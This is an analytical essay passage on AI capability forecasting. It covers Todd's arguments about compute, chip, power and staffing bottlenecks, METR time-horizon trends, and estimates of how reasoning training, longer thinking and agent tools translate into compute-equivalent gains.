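Todd argues that compute and research staff can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. Companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars on clusters that could train a model with 100 times GPT-4's compute in 2028. Another hundredfold increase would cost trillions, which they could afford only if AI revenue grew to match.

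Todd thinks chips are a harder limit than money. In 2025 he wrote that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading AI chips, could comfortably produce five times as many, because phones still used most of its advanced capacity. By the revision, AI chips took about half of that capacity, which leaves room for only one more doubling before growth depends on new factories. Those factories need lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. He suggests that world chip production might grow by just 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute would grow by about 50% a year.

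Electricity is another constraint. AI chips could use 4% of US electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase would bring that to 40%. Todd grants that power is a small part of companies' costs, so they could pay two or three times as much for it.

Research staff are limited too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to 3,000 by March 2025. Todd thinks each discovery makes the next one harder, so steady progress requires an exponentially growing workforce. He expects the workforce's growth to slow in the early 2030s.

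Todd estimates that two years of progress at the recent pace would take three to five years if compute growth slowed, and five to seven if workforce growth slowed as well. The formula for effective compute gives similar answers. At 12x a year, effective compute grows 144x in two years. The same growth would take 3.3 years if compute grew 1.5x a year and efficiency still grew 3x, and 6.1 years if both grew 1.5x. A chip shortage would probably be closer to the second case, because researchers need compute for experiments and, as Gundlach and colleagues found, some of the largest efficiency gains depend on scale.

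AI could prevent the slowdown by earning enough to pay for more chips or by doing the research itself. On the second possibility, *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) cites METR's estimate of progress at Anthropic as evidence that extra research labour can roughly double the pace before a lack of compute stops it. Davidson thinks this rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks but not a compute bottleneck later.

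In 2025 Todd thought transformative AI by around 2030 and a slowdown were about equally likely. In the revised 80,000 Hours article, he puts 40% on transformative AI within the next few years, 30% on slower progress that still reaches it before 2036, and 30% on everything else, including decades in which AI remains a tool. He says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day, so even their order is uncertain.

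### METR's time horizons

Todd relies heavily on METR's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes with 50% success. He reports that it doubled every seven months before 2024 and has doubled every four months since. In March 2025, the best models could do tasks of about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours in November 2026, on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. They estimate a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or about tenfold growth a year.

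The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

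Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the progress up to 2024 look less impressive, but it can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, when the leading models were already past that range.

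### Work without checkable answers

The strongest objection Todd considers is that AI will become superhuman at well-defined tasks such as coding and maths, but not at the long, messy projects that make up most of many jobs. These projects depend on a lot of context, and nobody can quickly check whether the work is good, so RL has little to reward. The training data also contains few examples of them. If half of a programmer's job is coding and AI makes that half ten times faster, the whole job still takes 55% as long, so the programmer becomes only 1.8 times as productive. AI would remain a tool, revenue would level off and investment would slow.

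Todd replies that skills learned on checkable problems carry over to others. For example, o1 improved at legal reasoning, apparently without specific training in it. AI can also grade work that has no definite answer, since it is easier to judge a good business strategy than to devise one. His most important evidence is that METR found AI improving at a similar rate on the messier tasks in its collection, though from a lower starting point.

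Newer results confirm the lower starting point. In METR's November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when a program scores it.

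The rate of improvement is more contested. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares projected time horizons with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, he projects a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September 2026, while the companies' figures work out at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 for Google. Much of the gap comes from his projection, which he derives from a combined index of benchmark scores. Todd quotes an 80% horizon of only three hours from METR for the same month, which is still about 15 times OpenAI's figure.

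Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the projections imply. If this slower growth continued, it would seriously weaken Todd's reply, which depends on messy work improving about as fast as checkable work. But four months of data from one company is too little evidence to settle the matter.

### How Todd's forecasts fared

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored his own predictions in October. His central claim was that all four drivers would keep working through 2028, and so far they have. Most of his numerical predictions for maths and coding were much too low.

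| Measure | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR horizon at 80% success | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| AI solves a major open maths problem | 7% chance by end of 2027 | Solved in September 2026 |
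| Annualised revenue of leading AI companies | $225 billion by end of 2026 | About $100 billion by July 2026 |

One of the two mistakes Todd names was hedging between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one that followed. This made his March 2025 projection too low. He projected that the 50% time horizon would grow from 30 minutes at the end of 2024 to six hours by the end of 2026. Doubling every seven months gives 5.4 hours, and doubling every four months gives 32 hours. METR's November figure was 27 hours.

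In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) describes a similar hedge. In January 2026 she forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, only a little above the slow trend. Within weeks a new model reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. The forecast now looks fairly accurate, although METR has since changed its tasks.

Todd's other mistake was to expect benchmark scores to rise by a fixed number of points. If a score goes from 2% to 4% in six months, he now thinks steady progress would take it from 10% to 20% in the same time, not to 12% as he had expected. The doubling has to stop as scores approach 100%, but the two forecasts differ greatly while scores are still low.

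Todd's list of drivers could be right while his numbers were wrong because he had no formula for turning a given amount of RL or longer thinking into a benchmark score. The drivers gave him reasons to expect progress to continue, but he estimated its speed from past scores. His claim about the drivers would have held even if progress had been much slower, just as it held when pretraining slowed, so its success only modestly supports his dates.

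His largest misses were also all in maths and programming, where computers can check many of the answers. On less tidy measures, he correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and he thinks only his revenue forecast may prove too high. This is roughly what one would expect if the objection about messy work were at least partly right.

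## Whether reasoning training, longer thinking and agent tools can be counted as compute

A forecast built on effective compute can include reinforcement learning, longer thinking and agent tools only if each can be converted into an equivalent amount of training compute. Neither Aschenbrenner nor Todd gave conversion rates for all three. Researchers have estimated several, mostly for tasks with checkable answers.

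### Compute-equivalent gain

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit called the compute-equivalent gain. They measure the score of a model trained with compute C after adding a technique, then estimate C′, the training compute a model of the same kind would need to reach that score without the technique. The gain is C′/C. A gain of 5x means that the technique raised the score as much as training with five times the compute would have.

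The team worked from published results and ran no experiments of its own. These results often gave only a lower bound on the gain. In one published experiment, a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a second copy, trained as a checker, picked the most promising. With this help, a model with 6 billion parameters beat one with 175 billion. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 26x.

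In another case the team could estimate the gain itself. Training the checker on every step of a solution, instead of only the final answer, raised the score by 8 percentage points. About 200 times as much pretraining compute had raised it by 20 points, so

gain = 200^(8/20) ≈ 8x

The unit can also mislead. If the extra pretraining had added only 10 points, the same 8-point improvement would have counted as about 70x under this formula. A huge gain may just mean that extra pretraining does little for scores on that test.

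Most of the techniques gave gains of more than 5x, and many gave more than 20x. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically took less than 1% of its pretraining compute, but some techniques needed much more compute for each answer.

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Over 9x on many benchmarks | 10x |
| Calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20x on facts, maths and dates | Unchanged |
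| Picking the best of 100 solutions | Over 26x on a maths benchmark | 200x |
| LATS, a form of agent scaffolding | Over 10x on short programming problems | About 80x |
| InstructGPT's training on human feedback | Over 3,900x at following instructions, none on many other language tests | Unchanged |

A gain on one benchmark often fails to carry over to another, even within mathematics. Google's Minerva was a language model trained further on carefully cleaned scientific text. Davidson and colleagues estimated that this extra training was worth a 1,700x increase in training compute on competition problems, but only 5x on easier word problems. When Minerva also gave its most common answer from many attempts, the estimates became 1,200,000x and 6x. Davidson's team considered some of these figures implausibly high.

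A forecaster also can't simply multiply the gains, because two techniques may prevent the same mistakes and the product would count that improvement twice. Multiplying the first three rows of the table gives about 4,700x, which is roughly the growth in physical compute between GPT-2 and GPT-4. The team suspected that the combined gains are far smaller than the product, but found few studies that had tested this. Gains also vary with scale, as they do for algorithmic efficiency. For example, chain of thought helps large models more than small ones.

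Agent tools are the hardest to convert into compute. A bare language model can't browse the web or run code, however much pretraining it has had, so C′ does not exist for many agent tasks. Davidson and colleagues therefore call the unit meaningless in such cases and suggest comparing one agent design with another. Situational Awareness cites their survey for typical gains of 5x to 30x. That range fairly summarizes the gains from single techniques on benchmarks, but it can't be used to measure the step from chatbot to remote worker.

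### Trading thinking for training

Test-time compute looks easier to convert, because it and training compute are both measured in FLOP. Aschenbrenner takes his conversion rate from *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021). Jones trained programs to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. The programs choose moves by searching through possible continuations, and Jones varied how far they searched after training. On a 9×9 board, a 10-fold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold (1.2 OOM) increase in test-time compute.

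Aschenbrenner expected models to gain 4 OOMs of useful thinking. At the Hex rate,

4 / 1.2 ≈ 3.3 OOMs of training compute

He rounded this to 3, very roughly the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and made clear that the estimate depended on language models behaving like Hex programs. But 4 OOMs is an extrapolation even for Hex, because Jones's searches ranged from 1 to 512 positions, which is 2.7 OOMs of test-time compute and worth about 2.3 OOMs of training compute. Each program's performance also levelled off as its search grew. A Hex program applies the rules exactly, so it never gets the position after a move wrong, whereas a language model can make a mistake at any step of its reasoning.

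In *Trading Off Compute in Training and Inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) compared five techniques. As a rule of thumb, each could save about 1 OOM of training compute by using somewhat more than 1 OOM of extra compute at test time. The limits depended heavily on the task. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* reproduces their figures for repeated attempts. If answers are easy to check, as when a program has to pass a set of tests, 6 OOMs of test-time compute can replace 3 OOMs of training compute. If answers are hard to check, test-time compute can replace at most 1 OOM of training compute, which takes 1.45 OOMs. Combining techniques usually saves no more than 2 to 3 OOMs of training compute, because they interfere with one another.

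Todd relies on this work for his claim that users could pay 100,000 times more for an answer and get abilities two years early. His note in the 80,000 Hours article equates that much extra thinking with 1,000 times more training compute, but the passage he quotes gives only 2 OOMs, or 100x, and only "in some cases". The original does give 3 OOMs for answers that are easy to check, but this requires 6 OOMs more thinking. At that rate, 100,000 times more thinking is worth about 300x more training compute. The 100x figure fits his two-year claim better, because when effective compute grows 12x a year, a 100x gain takes 1.9 years and a 1,000x gain takes 2.8.

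Measurements on reasoning models give a rate similar to the one for Hex. In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) compared the best models at different levels of training compute. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, the science test described earlier, models trained with about 10²⁵ FLOP needed 111,300 tokens and models trained with about 10²⁴ needed 1.6 million. He reports this difference as 1.4 OOMs, but it is a factor of 14, or about 1.2 OOMs. He also counted tokens rather than FLOP, and smaller models use less compute per token, so the true rate may be somewhat better. The figure is rough because the models also differed in ways other than training compute.

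Scores still levelled off in models from every period he examined, though newer models could generally use more tokens before that happened. The benefit of extra tokens also varied by task. He compared two OpenAI models, the larger trained with about nine times as much compute. The larger model gained five times as much per extra token on a scientific coding test, but the smaller one gained more on a test of agents.

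The table applies each rate to Aschenbrenner's 4 OOMs of extra thinking.

| Source of the rate | Thinking needed to replace 1 OOM of training | Value of 4 OOMs of thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Hex | 1.2 OOMs | 3.3 OOMs if extrapolated, 2.3 within the range tested |
| Repeated attempts, cheap to check | 2 OOMs | 2 OOMs |
| Repeated attempts, expensive to check | 1.45 OOMs | 1 OOM, the limit |
| Reasoning models on GPQA Diamond | 1.2 OOMs | 3.3 OOMs if scores did not level off |

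Aschenbrenner's figure of 3 OOMs is therefore near the top of the range. It is most believable in areas such as mathematics and programming, where a model can check its work as it goes.

### How much RL buys

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, from August 2025, estimated how much extra pretraining compute would have matched the gains from the first round of reasoning training. It fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's models, and found that GPT-4o would have needed about 9 times as much compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. Across other benchmarks and pairs of models, gains ranged from 1x to 100x, with a central estimate of about 10x. Reasoning training probably added less than 20% to these models' training compute, which is small compared with the typical gain.

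These gains include the effect of longer thinking. Epoch AI found that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally in Anthropic's models, with a central estimate of roughly 3x each. Longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many tokens to get its 3x, a much worse rate than in Hex. About a tenth of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, attributes more of the gain to longer thinking. On GPQA Diamond, he credits RL with 9 percentage points when answer length is held fixed, and longer reasoning with another 15. On a mock version of AIME, a high-school maths competition, he credits RL with 4 points and longer reasoning with 45. Ord and Epoch AI disagree partly because he measures gains in percentage points and Epoch AI measures them in multiples of compute.

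Ord also argued in October 2025 that RL scales poorly. In OpenAI's charts for o1, 100 times as much thinking raised its AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much RL raised it only from about 33% to 66%. He inferred that RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as thinking for the same improvement. He then assumed that 1,000 times more thinking gives the same gain as 100 times more pretraining, so achieving that gain through RL would take 1,000,000 times more RL.

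The last number depends heavily on the rate assumed for thinking. Ord cites Jones for that rate, but Jones's Hex result implies 15², or about 225, times more thinking to match a 100x gain in training. Doubling the orders of magnitude again gives about 50,000 times more RL, a twentieth of Ord's figure. That would still be far too expensive once RL is a large part of training.

Ord's argument centers on how much compute it takes to scale up RL. A tenfold increase in RL barely changed total training compute when RL was a tiny share of it, but once RL and pretraining use equal amounts, another tenfold increase raises the total by 5.5x. Ord thought the leading companies were close to that point, and concluded that further gains would come mainly from longer thinking.

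One critic replied to Ord that pretraining had not stalled, citing GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute and scored ten times as high on SWE-bench, a software engineering test. Ord answered that the improvement felt smaller than earlier jumps and that OpenAI had soon withdrawn the model. Ord's estimate for RL also rests on a few charts from one company, and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart.

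Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, had much better data, from more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They trained models on maths problems and found that the success rate R on similar, unseen problems followed an S-curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

Here C is RL compute, R₀ is the starting success rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B sets how steep the curve is. When fitted to the first half of a run of 100,000 chip-hours, the curve accurately predicted the second half.

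In one comparison, their best method had a B of about 2, which means that going from 10% to 90% of the possible improvement takes only nine times as much compute. This is far steeper than Ord's slope, though it describes one model in one run, tested on the kind of problem it was trained on. Beyond 90%, another tenfold increase in compute adds very little. So no single exchange rate for RL can be right, because the return depends on how close the model is to its ceiling.

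But developers can raise the ceiling. With an older training method, more precise arithmetic in one part of the network raised it from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed its early progress but also raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook a smaller one while using a sixth of the RL compute. So the drivers multiply one another's value to some extent. Khatri and colleagues leave a scaling law that covers both pretraining and RL to future work.

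In 2026, time horizons kept doubling as quickly as before, which is evidence against the slowdown that Ord's argument suggested. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* found that scores on its combined index had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, up from 8 before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Ord's slope could still be right, because better RL methods, larger base models and much longer thinking could all have kept scores rising, and he expected thinking to get longer.

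### Paying once or on every use

A forecaster also needs to know whether a gain comes from training, which uses the same amount of compute however many people use the model, or from longer thinking, which uses more compute for every answer. If each task takes 10,000 times as much thinking, a data centre that could run a million copies of a model can run only the equivalent of 100. Aschenbrenner's 4 OOMs of extra thinking might make a model as good as one with 1,000 times the training compute, but the developer could not also run millions of copies at that level without far more chips.

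In an example from Epoch AI, a company uses 1 unit of compute to train a model and 100 to answer its users. If one OOM of training compute can replace one OOM of test-time compute, the company can train with 10 units, answer with 10 and provide the same quality for 20 units instead of 101. In general, if α OOMs of test-time compute replace β OOMs of training compute, total compute is lowest when training takes a share α/(α + β). At the Hex rate, that share is about 55%. Companies with many users therefore have reason to train models to achieve what longer thinking would, while someone who wants a single important proof may prefer to use longer thinking.

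Ord (2025) argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the effects of extra test-time compute depend crucially on whether companies use it to serve customers or as part of training. They can use it in training by having a new model learn from the answers that an older one reached slowly. This compute is needed only once, and a forecaster should count it as training compute.

Thinking is also getting cheaper. Ruiloba Portilla estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a broad index of benchmarks falls about 73-fold a year, although his estimates varied widely with the method. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the capacity to run agents grew 4.6x in a year while compute capacity grew 2.6x. Each unit of compute could therefore support about 1.8 times as much agent work.

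### How forecasting models handle these gains

The simplest approach is to add another multiplier. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in effective compute from pretraining at over 10x a year, then adds post-training improvements to reach the equivalent of more than 30x. This implies that post-training contributes about 3x a year, or 243x over five years. The paper cites a survey by Davidson and colleagues that measured the size of individual gains but not how often new ones arrive. To sustain 3x a year, new techniques must keep arriving, and their benefits must add to those of earlier techniques across many tasks.

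Another option is to count everything as algorithmic efficiency. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least training compute that models have needed to reach each level on a benchmark index. That requirement fell by about 60x a year, compared with roughly 3x in the pretraining studies. A measure based on finished models counts everything that raised their scores as efficiency, including RL and longer thinking. It also measures how much less compute later models need to match existing abilities, and matching them may be easier than reaching new ones.

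The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, relies more on time horizons. Like a benchmark index, these don't require converting RL or scaffolding into FLOP. In the group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, AI fully automates coding and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Its newer model, released in December 2025, projects time horizons and lets forecasters include slower growth in training compute and research staff. But any forecast that links past horizons to compute growth must assume that compute will keep producing as much progress as before. The one-off shift towards RL after 2024 makes that assumption doubtful.

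*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029. When their model allowed for slower growth in compute and staff, this period moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. By July 2026, preliminary data had raised the estimated pace to about 75%, which would put the period between about August 2027 and the end of 2028 without the allowance for slower growth.

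The results behind the 65% average vary widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified was 74.5% in mid-2025, well below the scenario's 85%, while OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario. Time horizons at 80% success grew 1.04 times as fast as in the trajectory the group meant to publish, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the one it mistakenly graphed.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also estimated, though they were very unsure, that no company had yet completed a training run substantially larger than GPT-4.5's, which was released in February 2025. If they are right, time horizons grew about as fast as predicted in a year when the largest training run grew little, and a forecast based only on that run's physical compute would have missed most of the year's progress.
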